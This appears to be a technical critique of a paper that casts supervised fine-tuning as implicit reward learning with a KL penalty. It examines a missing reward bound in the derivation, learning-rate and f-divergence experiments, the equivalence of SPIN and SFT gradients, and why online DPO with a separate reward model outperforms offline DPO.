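The reward must therefore stay between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The reward that attains the maximum for total variation takes only these two values, according to a table in *IQ-Learn* (2021), except where the two distributions agree. Wang and colleagues state the restriction on $r$ in two successive lines of their proof and leave it out of the next. The implicit reward in SFT has no such limit.

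The omission changes the optimal policy. If the expert always says "blue." and beta is 1, the policy that minimises total variation plus the KL penalty gives "blue." a probability of only 0.405, whereas SFT trains the policy toward a probability of 1. The RLHF optimum is also 0.405 when "blue." has a reward 1 higher than the other answers.

Without the bound, the reward can grow indefinitely wherever the policy and the expert differ, so the maximum over rewards is infinite unless the policy and expert match exactly. The derivation therefore minimises a KL penalty subject to an exact match, and this constraint determines the policy whatever the penalty.

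The argument does hold if beta is small enough for the reward that SFT learns to fit within the bound, because total variation then gives the same policy as SFT. For the demonstrations split 60%, 30% and 10%, any beta up to 0.37 is small enough. At such values, however, the KL penalty is too weak to move the optimum. If the data contain only one demonstration per prompt, every other answer has a probability of zero under $p$, so no positive beta is small enough.

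### Why SFT has no pull towards the reference

The reference model ends up as a constant in this derivation, so Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT lacks a KL constraint. The conclusion is right, but it already follows from the SFT loss, which contains no reference model. The KL penalty in the starting objective does have a gradient, but it stopped affecting the result once the missing bound forced perfect imitation.

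*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different objective, in which the penalty does affect the result. It writes fine-tuning as minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the policy, plus beta times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. For demonstrations, this is the SFT loss with a KL penalty. In the example where the expert always says "blue.", the policy that minimizes this objective gives that answer a probability of 0.58 when beta is 1. The objective becomes plain SFT only when beta is zero.

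### What the experiments support

Besides lowering the SFT learning rate to make up for the missing penalty, Wang and colleagues tried two other f-divergences, for which $f^*(-r)+r$ isn't zero. This term equals $r^2/4$ for Pearson χ² and $r^2/(1+r)$ for squared Hellinger, so both bring the reference model back into the gradient. The table shows percentage win rates after DPO, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates corrected for length.

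| SFT stage before DPO | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual learning rate | 17.3 | 19.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Lower learning rate | 19.4 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| Pearson χ² | 20.1 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| Squared Hellinger | 19.6 | 19.9 | 23.6 | 22.0 |

Mistral gains even more from the lower rate on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2. (The AlpacaEval 2 gain is 38% in relative terms. The "up to 25%" in the abstract by Wang and colleagues seems to come from their SimPO runs.) But the models in the first row are checkpoints the SimPO developers released. Wang and colleagues re-evaluated them without retraining, so other differences in training could account for part of the gain.

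We would also expect a lower learning rate to help without any theory of rewards. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that cutting the SFT learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, the same change that Wang and colleagues made for Llama, raised the score on an instruction-following test from 54.4 to 68.9. The model scored 73.9 before SFT, so the lower rate mostly prevented damage. With the lower rate, the score on one set of competition maths problems fell by less than a point. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also cites work in which smaller rates gave a better balance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Less forgetting of the base model's abilities is enough to explain these results.

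The theory also doesn't predict how much to lower the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues cut by a factor of 4 for Llama and 20 for Mistral. A closer test would retrain the baseline at the usual learning rate with an explicit KL penalty.

The runs with other divergences come closest to that test. At the lower rate, they gained between 0.2 and 2.1 points over SFT on AlpacaEval 2. Most of these gains could be noise, because the benchmark has only 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 20% a standard error of about 1.4 points. The printed Pearson and Hellinger losses also don't quite follow from the derivation, because they omit the $\beta\log Z_r$ term that the general formula subtracts. Wang and colleagues estimate $\log Z_r$ from the logits, so a model could improve either printed loss by adding a constant to its logits, without changing any probability. Their code may include the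 missing term.

Both alternative losses gave slightly lower AlpacaEval scores than ordinary SFT before DPO and slightly higher ones after it. Similar reversals occur when reinforcement learning follows SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones but led to much lower scores after reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026), which uses the pretrained model to guide SFT, had the best overall results after reinforcement learning among the methods compared. This result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' view that staying close to the pretrained model can help later training, but that could be true even if SFT isn't a search for a reward.

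One of their own experiments shows how strongly the two losses can work against each other. They split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated SFT and DPO stages. The length-controlled win rate reached 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO stages, but each following SFT stage brought it back to about 5%. The fourth DPO stage didn't raise it again. Evidently the losses can share a subspace without having a common target, which is unsurprising because that subspace contains every policy.

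### When a preference loss reduces to SFT

Swamy and colleagues prove a more exact equivalence for SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the chosen answer and a sample from the policy as the rejected one. If the loss uses the margin without the sigmoid, its average gradient equals the SFT gradient.

The example with three one-token answers shows why. The policy gives "blue", "grey" and "green" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the demonstration is "blue". Each pair raises the logit of "blue" by one unit and lowers the rejected token's logit by one unit.

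| Rejected token | How often the policy samples it | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blue" | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "grey" | 30% | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "green" | 50% | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The averages equal the logit changes from an SFT step on "blue". Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to one.

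Ordinary DPO breaks this equivalence in two ways. Its rejected answers come from a fixed dataset, so the gradient from lowering their probability no longer averages to zero. The sigmoid also weights pairs differently once training has begun. On the first step, all the weights are equal, so SPIN with a sigmoid would still move the policy in the SFT direction.

The paper's other theorems equate RLHF with DPO, not DPO with SFT. RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, optimisation is exact, and the network can represent the best policy. In these theorems, the "likelihood" in the paper's title is the likelihood of the preference labels.

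### Why the form of the reward can matter

In practice, RLHF and DPO perform differently even under nearly matched conditions. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, had the policy write 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, although it used no extra human labels.

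Their explanation is that judging a finished summary is simpler than writing one. A separate reward model only has to score the whole summary, while a policy used as a reward model has to divide that score among the tokens, so each logit must reflect the value of everything that could follow. When they trained both on the same data, starting from the same checkpoint, the separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better.

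If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as writing it. The advantage shrank to about 1 point for two-word summaries. It vanished when summaries were scored by word overlap with a human-written summary, a score that a reward model can predict only if it knows the human-written summary. The evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they considered.

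If they are right, two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a reward can need different amounts of data. SFT's implicit reward is also written through a policy's token probabilities, so it would probably be harder to learn than an explicit one, but they didn't test this for SFT.
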